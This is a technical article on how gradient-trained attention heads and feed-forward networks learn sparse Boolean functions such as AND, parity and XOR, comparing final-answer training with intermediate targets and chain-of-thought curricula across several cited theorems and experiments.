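With enough data, finding the support of an AND is easy. Every relevant bit is 1 in every string labelled 1, so a learner can keep the positions that are always 1 in those strings and discard the rest. Each string labelled 1 eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant positions. The table shows how many uniform random examples this rule needs to find the exact support with at least 99 per cent probability, for $n=100$.

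| Relevant bits $k$ | Examples per label of 1 | Examples needed to find the support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | about 140 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 19,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 19 million |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | about $2\times10^{16}$ |

The number of examples roughly doubles with each extra relevant bit, but the computation stays simple, since the rule reads each example once.

Averaged gradients need only about three times as many examples as this rule. Each relevant bit's correlation with the label is only $2^{1-k}$, but once the model's constant term has fitted the average label, the examples labelled 0 contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the sampling noise falls from the usual $1/\sqrt N$ to about $2^{1-k/2}/\sqrt N$. The relevant bits then stand out from the noise after roughly $55\cdot2^k$ examples. For a linear model learning AND from uniform bits, there is therefore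 little difference between the information in the labels and the information a gradient can use.

A different input distribution can remove the difficulty. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.98 instead of 0.5, AND with $k=50$ equals 1 on 36 per cent of strings. Each string labelled 1 eliminates fewer irrelevant positions, because most irrelevant bits are also 1, but the elimination rule needs only about 1,200 examples instead of $2\times10^{16}$.

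Hu and colleagues note that learners might succeed on more favourable data or with regularisation, which constrains the weights during training. The example with biased bits confirms that other data can help. Regularisation cannot help on the uniform data they study, because it adds no information about which positions form the support. It would help only if it favoured the correct positions from the start, and their theorem averages over all supports.

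They also restrict their results to one layer with one head, to functions in which changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the answer, and to cases where the relevant bits make up a fixed fraction of the input. They leave other degrees of sparsity open, which matters because the table shows that three relevant bits among 100 take only about 140 examples. They report no experiments and leave tighter constants for future research.

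They also concede that their positive result needs training signals that expose the hidden support, and that practitioners seldom have such signals. In that result, the model receives a separate target for each pair of relevant bits, and each target is 1 on a quarter of all strings. Training with these targets therefore also differs from training without them in how much the data reveal.

### Missing information and failed optimisation

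The part of the two papers' claims that holds up is that finding a support can be impossible because the labels do not identify it. Parity is difficult for a different reason, since its labels identify the support but averaged gradients do not reveal it. The table compares the two difficulties for uniform random strings of 100 bits. The gradient column assumes a linear model whose constant term has already fitted the average label.

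| Function | Examples that are enough to identify the support | Examples for averaged gradients to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, $k=51$ | at most about 4,500 | about 4,500 |
| AND, $k=3$ | about 140 | about 400 |
| AND, $k=50$ | about $2\times10^{16}$ | about $6\times10^{16}$ |
| Parity, $k=50$ | slightly more than 100 | none of any number, since every single-bit correlation is zero |

In the last row, the statistical query bounds would still apply to a model that can represent parity, but Gaussian elimination finds the support from the same labels.

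If a head fails on a task, running an unrestricted method on the same examples can help to show why. If that method succeeds, the data contain the answer and the fault lies in the head or its training, so a different optimiser, starting point or architecture may help. If a method that checks every possible support fails, the data are insufficient, and only more examples, a different input distribution or additional labels can help.

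Intermediate targets can address either problem. They supply information that the final labels lack for AND with large $k$, and they give the gradient a signal it would not otherwise have for parity.

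## Training with intermediate targets

An intermediate target is the correct value of some step between the input and the answer, such as the product of two relevant bits. Adding such targets to the loss changes the average gradient, even if the head, its starting weights and the optimiser stay the same. A single head that gets no usable signal from final answers can then find the hidden support (the set of relevant bits), in some cases after one update.

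### Products of pairs

Hu and colleagues split the $k$ relevant bits of an AND into $k/2$ pairs and supply the product of each pair as a separate target. Multiplying the pair products together gives the AND. Their head has one output position per pair, each with its own $n$ learned scores, all initialized to zero. They call the method teacher forcing, although no later step takes the products as inputs.

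At the start, every output is the plain average $\bar z$ of all $n$ bits. For a pair with product $p$, gradient descent moves the score of position $j$ in proportion to

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E\big[(p-\bar z)(x_j-\bar z)\big].$$

With bits coded as 0 and 1, the average of $p\,x_j$ is 1/4 if position $j$ belongs to the pair, because then $p\,x_j=p$, and 1/8 otherwise. The remaining terms are the same for every position, so the gap between the two correct scores and the others grows at a rate of $1/(8n)$, regardless of $k$.

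The gap of 1/8 is the covariance between the pair's product and each of its bits. The covariance between the full AND and a relevant bit is only $2^{-(k+1)}$. The covariances for larger groups fall between these two values, as the table shows for $k=32$.

| Bits covered by one target | Covariance with each of those bits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0020 |
| 16 | 0.0000076 |
| 32 (the full AND) | 0.00000000012 |

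With $N$ examples, sampling adds an error of about $1/(4\sqrt N)$ to each of these averages. For $n=100$ and $k=32$, about 300 examples are enough for the first gradient to separate every pair from the other positions. Groups of four would need about 5,000 examples, and groups of eight would need more than a million.

One step must also create a score gap large enough for the softmax to concentrate. With $n=100$ and a learning rate of 8,000, an exact gradient gives a gap of $8000/800=10$. The two correct positions get a weight of 0.499 each, and the other 98 share 0.002. To estimate the support, Hu and colleagues sum each position's weights over all the pairs and double the result. In this example, the estimate is within 0.002 of 1 on the support and within 0.001 of 0 elsewhere.

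Sampled gradients make the two correct weights unequal, since the large learning rate also magnifies the noise. With 10,000 examples, a typical pair would get weights of about 0.57 and 0.43, which give estimates of 1.14 and 0.86. Rounding these estimates still gives the right support.

The general theorem assumes that $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$ and that $N$ is at least of order $n^\epsilon$, for any chosen $\epsilon>0$. The learning rate is of order $n^{1+\epsilon/8}$. After one step, the score gap is of order $n^{\epsilon/8}$, while the noise in the scores and the largest error in the estimated support are both at most of order $n^{-\epsilon/8}$. The result still holds if the gradient has small errors.

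The proof puts the weight of each irrelevant position at $e^{-\Omega(n)}$, which is too small, because a score gap of order $n^{\epsilon/8}$ gives only $e^{-\Omega(n^{\epsilon/8})}$. The conclusion still holds for large enough $n$. But with $\epsilon=1$ and the proof's constants, the gap is $n^{1/8}/8$, which is 0.3 at $n=1{,}000$ and exceeds $\ln n$ only when $n$ is above $10^{20}$. A larger constant in the learning rate fixes this, as in the example with $n=100$.

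The head has learned the support, not the AND. Averaging its outputs over all the pairs gives the fraction of relevant bits that are 1, and a threshold on that fraction computes AND, OR or majority.

Hu and colleagues also allow wrong targets, and state that the method works if each pair's product is flipped with probability up to 1/3. Their inequality requires $3p\le 1/9$, where $p$ is now the flip probability, so it covers only $p\le 1/27$. The method still works over the full stated range, because random flips shrink the covariance from 1/8 to $(1-2p)/8$, which is still 1/24 at $p=1/3$. The smaller covariance means that the method needs more examples.

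### A tree of XORs

Targets for pairs don't help with parity under the same model. The XOR of two bits is uncorrelated with either bit, so a linear readout gets no signal.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki solve $k$-bit parity with a fixed feed-forward layer. They assume $k$ is a power of two and compute the parity as a binary tree of pairwise products. With relevant positions 2, 5, 7 and 11, the steps are $x_2x_5$, then $x_7x_{11}$, then the product of those two results. The full computation takes $k-1$ steps, and the model writes each result as a new token that later steps can attend to.

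The feed-forward layer applies a function $\varphi$ to the head's output, with $\varphi(0)=-1$ and $\varphi(\pm1)=1$. Two equal bits average to ±1 and two different bits average to 0, so $\varphi$ turns the average of a pair into its XOR. For example, $\varphi(t)=-\cos(\pi t)$ meets all the conditions required of $\varphi$.

The same function also gives the gradient a signal for XOR. Near zero, $\varphi(t)\approx-1+ct^2$, and the signal comes from the $ct^2$ term, as it did from the quadratic layer in the Fourier-gap calculation. If a step can attend to $M$ earlier tokens and starts with equal attention weights, the scores of the two correct positions rise relative to the others at a rate of $2c/M^2$.

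Under teacher forcing, the training data supply the correct earlier results as inputs and the correct next result as the target. Each of the $k-1$ steps becomes a separate XOR problem with its own list of scores, and the steps at the top of the tree are no harder to learn than those at the bottom. Kim and Suzuki prove that one gradient update learns any parity in the class, with an error of at most order $n^{-\epsilon/8}$, if $N$ is at least of order $n^{2+\epsilon}$. This holds even with gradient errors of the size they allow in their impossibility theorem for training on final answers.

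Parity needs more examples than products of pairs because its signal shrinks like $1/n^2$ rather than $1/n$. The required $n^{2+\epsilon}$ examples may be more than necessary, because the proof bounds the noise from each pair of earlier tokens separately and adds up the bounds. A direct estimate of the total noise suggests that a number of examples proportional to $n$, up to logarithmic factors, would be enough.

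At test time the model writes all $k-1$ steps itself, so an early error could spread to later steps. Kim and Suzuki limit this by requiring $\varphi$ to be flat at 0 and ±1. With $\varphi(t)=-\cos(\pi t)$, an error of 0.05 in the head's average near 0 shrinks to about 0.012 in the written result.

### Using the model's own steps as inputs

Teacher forcing trains a model on correct earlier steps that it won't have at test time. Kim and Suzuki therefore also study training the model with its own outputs as inputs to later steps. The loss still compares every step with its correct value.

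An untrained model writes almost −1 at every step, because its uniform average is close to 0. Later steps then receive constants in place of parities, and errors compound along the chain. They make three changes to prevent this:

- Each step can attend only to levels of the tree below its own. The model can write a whole level at once, and the chain for $k=32$ takes 5 rounds where it took 31.
- The model also processes random strings without labels. If any step in the previous level gives nearly −1 on all of them, a filter sets the output of the current level to zero.
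- After every update, the algorithm rounds each score to the nearest integer.

Under these conditions, $\log_2k$ updates are enough, and the final error is exponentially small in a power of $n$. The proof shows by induction that each update solves one more level. Once a level is correct, learning the next one is essentially the teacher-forced problem.

Their experiments use ordinary small learning rates and leave out the rounding. They trained four versions of the model on parities of 64-bit strings. The results for $k=32$ were as follows.

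| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | loss stuck at the level of always predicting 0, attention nearly uniform |
| All steps as targets, own outputs as inputs | some steps learned, final answer never better than guessing |
| Own outputs as inputs, with the filter | solved, one level after another |
| Teacher forcing | solved |

The version trained on final answers also applied the head $k-1$ times, so it had the same capacity as the others. Replacing the repeated application with several layers didn't help. The second row shows that intermediate targets alone may not be enough. The last XOR is uninformative until every level below it is right, and without the filter the model never got all of those levels right.

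### How many examples the written steps save

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how many examples training needs, whereas Kim and Suzuki measure how many updates it needs. Its chain of thought consists of prefix parities, starting with the first relevant bit, then the XOR of the first two, and so on up to the answer. Each step combines the previous result with one new bit, so the head has to find only one position at a time.

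Their feed-forward layer receives the current token as well as the head's output, which turns the second-order signal into a first-order one. If the current result is 0, the next result equals the new bit, and if it is 1, the next result is the opposite of the new bit. Once the network separates these two cases, the bit at the correct position correlates perfectly with the target, and bits at other positions don't correlate with it at all. In their proof, the cases are separated from the start because different ReLU units are active for the two values of the current token.

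They prove that a one-layer transformer then learns parity in a constant number of gradient steps, from a number of examples proportional to $n$ up to logarithmic factors. The trained head puts almost all its weight on the single correct position. They also prove that without the written steps, the same architecture needs a number of examples exponential in $k$ if training passes over the data only a constant number of times. This second result depends on memory rather than on the precision of gradients, because the network has too few parameters to store the information it would need about past examples.

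The theorem about learning with the written steps assumes that $k$ lies between $n/\log^5(n/\delta)$ and $n/\log^4(n/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. With natural logarithms, that range contains no whole number of bits until $n$ exceeds 5,500, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments.

In those experiments, Wen and colleagues trained standard transformers on strings of 30 bits with $k$ from 1 to 4. They varied the number of layers and heads from 1 to 4, drew fresh examples for every batch, and recorded how many examples each model needed to classify every validation string correctly for the first time. This number grew exponentially with $k$ for every size of model when they trained without the steps, but roughly linearly when they included them.

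At $k=3$, a model with four layers of four heads learned the parity with or without the chain of thought, but needed more examples without it. In both runs, the attention weights concentrated on a few positions just as the accuracy jumped. Even at this size there are 4,060 possible supports, and the chain of thought replaces the choice among them with three separate choices among 30 positions.

At $n=100$, a transformer with one layer and one head failed within a budget of ten million examples whenever $k$ was 4 or more and it was trained without the steps. With the steps, it succeeded at every size tested from $k=20$ to $k=100$, and the number of examples it needed again grew about linearly with $k$. On 40-bit strings with $k=20$, the head attended mainly to that step's relevant bit at each written step.

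Repeated passes over a small dataset partly make up for missing intermediate steps. For $n=20$ and $k=6$, Wen and colleagues trained models without the steps on 10,000 stored strings, about 1 per cent of all possible strings. Most reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes, compared with 5 passes when the data included the steps. More data made learning worse. A model with four layers of four heads learned from 50,000 stored strings but failed with a million, where its attention stayed spread out. At $k=12$, every model trained without the steps failed, whereas training with the steps took 6 passes over 10,000 strings.

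The written steps therefore change both the number of examples and the amount of computation. Repetition can replace them when $k$ is small, but in these experiments it stopped working as a replacement between $k=6$ and $k=12$.

### Removing the written steps

The models above still write the steps when they answer. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) start with written prefix parities and remove them one at a time until the model gives the parity directly.

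Their model has one layer and one head with linear attention, which uses the scores themselves as weights and leaves out the softmax. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so this is a simpler object than the softmax head in the rest of the literature on parity. For bits coded as 0 and 1, the output at position $i$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\le i}W_{ij}\,a_j\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $\sigma$ is a fixed zigzag that equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones.

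Let $z_t$ be the parity of the first $t$ relevant bits. In the first phase, the model trains on the string followed by $z_1,\dots,z_k$, with every $z_t$ as a target. Phase $t$ drops $z_1$ through $z_{t-1}$ from the sequence, so the model must predict $z_t$ directly from the string. The last phase contains only strings and final answers.

A short calculation shows why removing one step leaves a solvable problem. Suppose the weights at the last input position are already 1 on the first $t-1$ relevant bits and 0 elsewhere. The weighted sum is then a whole number $s$, and the output is $z_{t-1}$. If training raises the sum by a small amount $u$, the output changes by $u$ when $s$ is even and by $-u$ when $s$ is odd. The change needed to reach $z_t$ is the new bit when $s$ is even and minus the new bit when $s$ is odd. The signs cancel, and the squared error is

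$$(u-x_{i_t})^2,$$

where $i_t$ is the position of the new bit. As long as $u$ stays between 0 and 1, training is ordinary linear regression on one input bit, and its solution adds a weight of 1 at the right position.

If training started from zero weights on the last phase's data, the first step would raise all the weights equally, because the average of $y\,x_j$ is 1/4 for every position when $k\ge2$. The curriculum succeeds on the same data because training enters the last phase with $k-1$ of the $k$ positions already learned.

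Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the procedure works with high probability if each phase uses a fresh batch of order $n^3$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and on the order of $n$ gradient steps. The final model computes the parity of every string in one pass. In the proof, they round the weights to whole numbers after each phase, but the method also worked in their experiments without rounding. They also start a few weights at −1 so that each step attends to the previous one. Only the guarantee for the written steps needs this initialization; the final direct answer is also correct when all weights start at zero.

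The result is weaker when training must also find the feed-forward layer. Tsilivis and colleagues trained full transformers to track a running sum modulo a fixed number over 15 to 25 inputs. The models learned the task when trained with written steps but not when trained on final answers. The curriculum often gave perfect accuracy on strings like those in training, even with a single layer, but much lower accuracy on strings whose sums followed a different distribution. They attribute the difference from the theorem mainly to the theorem's fixed zigzag, which means the model doesn't have to learn how to combine bits.

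The curriculum also works for a feed-forward network. In one experiment, the network received 25 input bits and, as extra inputs, the prefix parities of a hidden support of 12 bits, and 10 per cent of the labels were flipped. Training without the extra inputs failed. The network learned to do without them when they were set to zero one at a time, from last to first, and also when it trained on a random mixture of all these stages.

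### Do the targets give the answer away?

All these methods depend on someone who already knows the support, because computing the product of each relevant pair requires knowing which bits form the pairs. A learner who receives those products hardly needs a neural network, since a program could find the support by comparing each target with every pair of input columns.

Hu and colleagues concede the point about the support but argue that the comparison isolates the effect of supervision. One head can represent AND, and it learns the support with the extra targets but fails without them, so they conclude that the missing signal, not the architecture, must cause the failure.

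How far this reply holds depends on what the final labels already reveal. The table gives estimates of how many uniform random strings are enough for a program with unlimited computation to identify the support with 99 per cent probability when $n=100$ and $k=32$.

| Targets | Information per string | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Final AND only | 0.000000008 bits | about $8\times10^{10}$ |
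| Final parity only | 1 bit | about 94 |
| Products of 16 pairs | 13 bits | about 45 |
| XORs of 16 pairs | 16 bits | about 23 |
| 32 prefix parities | 32 bits | about 19 |

The prefix parities reveal the most, because the XOR of two neighbouring ones is one of the relevant bits. The table omits the higher levels of Kim and Suzuki's tree because the XORs of the 16 pairs determine them.

For parity, about 94 strings with final labels are enough to identify the support, and intermediate targets reduce that number by only about 70. Yet in the 64-bit experiments, adding these targets took the same model from no progress to a full solution. Most of the gain must therefore come from what the averaged gradient contains rather than from the small amount of extra information in the data.

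The reply is much weaker for AND. The pair products reduce the requirement from about 80 billion strings to 45 strings, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a missing gradient signal from the effect of missing information. The architecture also changes slightly, because the head needs a separate list of scores for each of the 16 targets, while a head trained on the final answer needs one.

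Tsilivis and colleagues answer the objection most directly for parity, although their curriculum uses the most revealing targets. Their model receives no hints in its last phase of training or when it answers. The earlier training with hints produces starting weights from which the remaining problem is easy.

Worked examples for real tasks provide less information than any of these targets, because the solution to one arithmetic problem doesn't show which words will matter in the next. Wen and colleagues compared the language model Qwen2-7B's attention on grade-school mathematics problems followed by either a worked solution or only the answer. Attention was more concentrated with the worked solutions, and even more so in a version of the model further trained on mathematical text. This matches their parity results, but the comparison shows how a trained model reads the steps and doesn't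 measure how many training examples the steps saved.

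## Training with more heads, and which parts are trained

Several theorems show that gradient training can find the relevant positions from final answers alone. Each assumes that part of the model is fixed in advance, and that part often supplies much of the solution.

### One head and one relevant token

In the simplest case, only one token determines the answer, and its position changes from input to input. Marion, Berthier and colleagues study this case in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*. Each input has $n$ tokens, which are random vectors with $d$ entries. The relevant token has a mean of $\sqrt{d/2}$ along a hidden marker direction, while the others have a mean of 0. The answer is the relevant token's component along a second hidden direction, plus noise.

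With $d=400$, the relevant token's marker component is about 14, and the other tokens' components are typically about 1 in size. A head that scores tokens by this component would almost always pick the right one, but a linear model applied to all the tokens cannot do this because it gives each position a fixed weight. For $n=10$ and an answer with variance 0.5, the best linear model has a squared error of 0.474, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0.

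The head learns two unit vectors, one for scores and one for values. Marion and colleagues replace softmax with the error function erf, an S-shaped function between −1 and 1, and apply it to each score separately after multiplying by a constant $\lambda$. Let $\kappa$ and $\nu$ measure how well the two learned vectors align with the marker and answer directions, where 1 is perfect. For small $\lambda$ and no label noise, the average error on their setup is close to

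$$\gamma^2(1-2\nu e+e^2)+(n-1)\frac{4\lambda^2}{\pi},\qquad e=\mathrm{erf}\big(\lambda\kappa\sqrt{d/2}\big),$$

where $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the answer and $e$ is the weight on the relevant token.

The product $\nu e$ explains how the head learns where to attend. When both alignments are 0, the gradient is zero and neither vector moves. This point is a saddle, so the error falls in some directions and rises in others. Once both alignments are slightly positive, each one strengthens the gradient that increases the other. The error falls as $e$ rises only while $e<\nu$, so attention must lag behind the value vector. This agrees with the simulations, in which the value vector aligned much sooner than the score vector. If both alignments start negative, the head learns the opposite of both directions, which gives the same predictions because erf is an odd function.

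At the end of training, with $\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives an error of about 0.11. Nearly all of it comes from the nine irrelevant tokens, whose weights erf keeps small but doesn't fully suppress. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax reaches the lowest possible error on this task when trained on the exact average loss, while linear attention cannot. With finite samples, softmax is no longer optimal but still consistently beats linear attention.

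The convergence theorem of Marion and colleagues assumes training on the exact average error and perpendicular hidden directions. It also assumes starting vectors that are perpendicular to the "wrong" hidden directions, which nobody can arrange without knowing those directions. In simulations from random starting vectors, training still found the solution when $\lambda$ decreased gradually, but not consistently when $\lambda$ was constant. Simulations with batches of five examples also succeeded.

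### Two heads learn XOR in one step

In single-location regression, the answer is linear in the relevant token, so the gradient has a first-order signal. XOR gives no first-order signal, but Han and Ghoshdastidar prove, in the current version of their paper, that two heads can still learn XOR on a hidden pair of bits in one step on the exact average loss.

In this model, every position has a fixed unit vector, and each of the two heads learns a query vector. A head's score for a position is the inner product of its query vector and the position's vector. The prediction is the product $z\tilde z$ of the two heads' outputs, and this readout is not trained.

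Suppose the relevant positions are 1 and 2, so that $y=x_1x_2$ with bits coded as ±1. Let $a_j$ and $\tilde a_j$ be the two heads' attention weights. The label's contribution to the push on score $i$ of the first head is $2a_i\,\mathbb E[y\,x_i\,\tilde z]$. For $i=1$, the product $y\,x_1$ is $x_2$, whose average with $\tilde z$ is $\tilde a_2$. The pushes are therefore

$$2a_1\tilde a_2\ \text{ for position 1},\qquad 2a_2\tilde a_1\ \text{ for position 2},\qquad 0\ \text{ for the rest},$$

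up to terms smaller by a factor of about $n$. Near uniform attention, the relevant scores rise at a rate of $2/n^2$, which is why the step size has to grow as $n^2$. With $n=100$, a step size of 50,000 creates a score gap of 10.

A large gap isn't enough. If both heads spread their weight evenly over the pair, each outputs $(x_1+x_2)/2$, and their product is 1 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ, so it never reaches −1. Two heads that start out identical stay identical, because they receive the same gradient.

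Han and Ghoshdastidar separate the heads by starting the second query vector at the negative of the first. If the first head weights position 1 $\rho$ times as heavily as position 2, the second weights position 2 $\rho$ times as heavily as position 1. The push on position 1 in the first head is then $\rho^2$ times the push on position 2, and the reverse holds in the second head. One large step turns this slight preference into an almost complete one, and $z\tilde z$ becomes close to $x_1x_2$.

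The initial preference is small. With vectors of size $d$, the proof guarantees a ratio of at least $1+1/d$ with probability at least $1-1/\sqrt d$. The theorem therefore requires a step size of at least $d^{3/2}n^2$ and $d\ge(\log n)^4$.

The number of trained parameters grows more slowly than $n$, but it is smaller than $n$ only for long inputs. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, $(\log n)^4$ exceeds $n$ until $n$ is about 5,500. At $n=100$, each head needs a vector of about 450 numbers, while a table with one score per position would need only 100. For an input of a million bits, the vector has about 36,000 numbers.

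The published bound for finite data requires $N\ge d\,n^4$ examples, or about $7\times10^{19}$ for $n=10{,}000$. The proof bounds the gradient on a single example by 8, but the gradient's typical size at the start of training is only about $2/n$. Using the typical size lowers the requirement to roughly $d\,n^2$, or about $7\times10^{11}$ examples, so training probably needs far fewer examples than the published bound.

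### Why one step needs softmax

Han and Ghoshdastidar also trained versions with linear attention and with erf applied to each score, and found that learning in one step depends on softmax. A calculation suggests that this is because the position vectors cannot all be perpendicular when $n$ is larger than $d$, so raising the scores of the relevant pair also changes the other scores by about $1/\sqrt d$ as much.

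At a million bits and $d=36{,}000$, each of these unwanted changes is less than 1 per cent of the wanted one. In linear attention they add up, and the irrelevant bits together would contribute about 27 times as much variance to the output as the relevant pair. With softmax, a gap of 30 leaves the irrelevant positions with less than a millionth of the weight combined.

With erf, a small step leads to the same problem as linear attention, because erf is nearly linear around zero. At the step size in the theorem, even the unwanted changes are large enough that erf maps them to almost exactly 1 or −1, so irrelevant positions count as much as relevant ones. Training the erf head in single-location regression avoids this by using many small steps and a $\lambda$ small enough for the number of tokens.

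### The earlier claim for k heads

The first version, from February 2025, claimed that $k$ trainable heads with a fixed zigzag readout learn the parity of any $k$ hidden bits, using a number of trained parameters proportional to $k$. It also claimed that gradient descent cuts the loss by a constant factor at every step. The current theorem covers only $k=2$.

The earlier proof guarantees only exponentially slow progress, and it also contains a sign error. Raising one position's score lowers every other attention weight, but the appendix adds this effect instead of subtracting it. This error leads to the conclusion that the gradients on different strings never oppose each other. With the correct sign they can, because 1s on opposite sides of a head's preferred direction pull the head in opposite directions.

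The method still worked in a small experiment with $n=20$ and $k=3$. With relevant positions 8, 11 and 18, each of the three heads put nearly all its weight on a different one. When two relevant positions were neighbours, such as 16 and 17, two heads could each split their weight evenly between both. The average over all heads is still correct, but the model would fail if each head had to choose a single position at test time.

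### Frozen heads and trained heads

The first version also asked what happens when training changes only the readout. Suppose $H$ heads have fixed scores, and a feed-forward layer with output weights $\alpha$ and input weights $\beta$ is trained on top. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that some support leaves a loss of at least

$$\Big(1-\frac{2H}{2^{(n-1)/(5H)}}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{5H^2\,\lVert\alpha\rVert\lVert\beta\rVert}{n}\Big)^2,$$

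with the exponent rounded up, where a model that always answers 0 has a loss of 1.

The proof ranks the positions by each head's scores. If we list fewer than $(n-1)/H$ top positions from each head, some position $p$ is on none of the lists. On most strings, higher-scored positions take nearly all the weight, and $p$ receives at most about $5H/n$ of it in each head. Flipping the bit at $p$ then barely changes the output, although it reverses the parity over any support that contains $p$.

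The bound depends heavily on the condition on the weights. For $n=1{,}000$ and three heads, it disappears once $\lVert\alpha\rVert\lVert\beta\rVert$ reaches about 22, which is not large for a trained network. A frozen head can pass on the whole string if every position has its own dimension and the head scores ones slightly above zeros. Its output then lists the weight each position received, which reveals every bit at a scale of about $1/n$. A feed-forward layer with weights of order $n$ can undo the scaling and learn as it would from the raw bits.

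The theorem therefore shows that a model with frozen heads needs either larger readout weights or more heads, but it doesn't show that attention has to be trained. With hard attention, where each head passes on only one token, the number of frozen heads must grow in proportion to $n$ whatever the readout.

The paper contrasts its transformer with feed-forward networks, which it proves need at least on the order of $n$ parameters. This bound follows almost directly, because any of the $n$ bits may be relevant and a network with no connection to a bit gives the same answer when that bit flips. Gradient descent changes the strength of connections but cannot create them, so the network must start with at least one connection to every bit.

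The transformer avoids the bound because its position vectors are fixed and do not count as trained parameters. A feed-forward network could do the same by computing each input weight from a fixed position vector and a few learned numbers, so the difference between the two reflects weight sharing more than attention.

### How heads come to specialise

The opposite starting vectors in the XOR theorem make the heads differ from the start, whereas heads normally have to specialize during training. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses this specialization in a version of the single-location task in which several hidden directions mark the relevant token. The mixture of directions varies between inputs, the target is the relevant token itself, and the model averages the outputs of $H$ softmax heads.

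Training has two phases. First, all heads move together towards the average marker direction, which takes a fixed amount of training time and on the order of $d$ examples. They then stay alike until they split, after a time proportional to $\log d$ and on the order of $d\log d$ examples. In a simulation with $d=10{,}000$, ten tokens and two heads, the shared phase took about 1 unit of time and the heads split at about 10.

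The logarithm appears because the heads initially differ only by random amounts of order $1/\sqrt d$. These differences grow exponentially, so they take time proportional to $\log d$ to become noticeable. In the XOR theorem, a single large step amplifies a similarly small difference.

After the split, heads learn the remaining directions one at a time, starting with the one that varies most across inputs. With ordinary softmax, a head usually learns a combination of directions rather than just one. Heads that begin on the wrong side can switch sides later, and in the simulations these switches lower the loss.

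Extra heads can also hurt performance. A softmax head's attention weights always sum to one, so a head that matches nothing in an input still adds an average of irrelevant tokens. Sagitova and colleagues prove that softmax attention cannot get below a minimum error when the marker can appear with either sign. Learning a weight for each head doesn't remove this error, because the weights are the same for every input.

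They propose normalising the scores over all heads together, so that a head with low scores on an input contributes almost nothing to the output for that input. With enough heads, this version reaches the lowest possible error if the marker takes finitely many values. However, the harm from extra heads depends on the task. They note that redundant heads become harmless in the limit in models of in-context regression, where a transformer fits a line to examples in its input.

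### Learning an attention layer from its outputs

All these results assume a special task or a special initialization. Chen and Li (2024), in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, ask whether any algorithm can recover an unknown attention layer from examples of its inputs and outputs. Each input is $n$ tokens of $d$ random bits, and the output is a vector at every position, so each example gives far more information than a Boolean label.

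Their algorithm learns a layer of $H$ heads from about $(nd)^{\Theta(H)}$ examples in time $(nd)^{O(H^3)}$, provided the weights satisfy several conditions that rule out degenerate cases. It narrows down a convex region that contains the unknown parameters. No earlier algorithm had a guarantee of this kind, even for one softmax head.

They also prove that, in the worst case, a statistical query learner needs $d^{\Omega(H)}$ queries or a tolerance as small as $d^{-\Omega(H)}$, even with two tokens. Under a cryptographic assumption, the problem is also hard for every polynomial-time algorithm when the number of heads grows polynomially. The statistical query bounds resemble the $n^k$ scaling of sparse parity, with the number of heads in place of $k$. However, the layers used to prove hardness violate the conditions of the positive result, so the algorithm's exponential dependence on $H$ may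 be avoidable when those conditions hold.

Neither result concerns gradient descent. Chen and Li do not explain why it succeeds on attention layers, a question they call largely open even for simple feed-forward networks.

### Width, data, time and luck

A learner without hints can still search in parallel. Edelman, Goel and colleagues, in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, the conference version of their 2023 paper, extend the statistical query bound to the probability of success. If a model has $r$ parameters and takes $T$ steps with gradient precision $\tau$, then for some support its chance of learning anything is at most about

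$$\frac{2\,r\,T}{\tau^2\binom nk},$$

assuming that the gradient errors are as unhelpful as possible. For $n=100$ and $k=10$, a model with 100,000 parameters, 1,000 steps and about 1,000 examples has at most a 1.2 per cent chance. Ten times as many parameters, steps or examples raises the limit to 12 per cent.

Edelman and colleagues show that wider feed-forward networks can learn from fewer examples if their starting weights are sparse. Each neuron begins with weight 1 on $s$ random positions out of $n$ and 0 elsewhere. The chance that these positions include all $k$ relevant bits is about $(s/n)^k$. A neuron that starts with all of them can ignore most irrelevant bits, so it needs fewer examples to find the relevant ones.

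For even $k$, a width of order $(n/s)^k$ is therefore enough if the number of training examples is of order $(s/k)^{k-1}n^2\log n$. The table gives the two factors that depend on $s$, without constants, for $n=100$ and $k=4$.

| Starting positions per neuron $s$ | Width factor $(n/s)^k$ | Data factor $(s/k)^{k-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15,000 | 11 |
| 25 | 256 | 240 |
| 51 | 15 | 2,100 |
| 99 | 1 | 15,000 |

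When $s$ is smaller than $k$, a lucky neuron starts with $s$ of the relevant positions and has to find only the other $k-s$. The proof for this case shows only that one gradient step produces a part of the network that approximates the parity, not that further training uses that part.

They then ran about 200,000 training runs on feed-forward networks, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed less data and fewer steps, although they had more capacity to overfit. Training often succeeded with far fewer than $n^k$ examples. In their smaller comparisons, starting each neuron on two random positions worked best. More data sometimes lowered the success rate of narrow networks, which the theory doesn't predict.

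The theorems don't cover attention, but a head could be lucky in its initial scores in the same way. If the two heads of the XOR model start with their weight spread evenly over the same $s$ positions, including the relevant pair, the signal is $2/s^2$ instead of $2/n^2$. With $n=100$ and $s=10$, it is 100 times stronger, but the chance that ten random positions include a given pair is about 1 in 110.

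### What a frozen readout supplies

The XOR theorem uses two heads because its readout is a product, but one head is enough with a different nonlinear readout. For example, the fixed readout $2z^2-1$ turns the average of the pair into $x_1x_2$, as Kim and Suzuki's fixed layer does, and using one head removes the need to keep two heads distinct.

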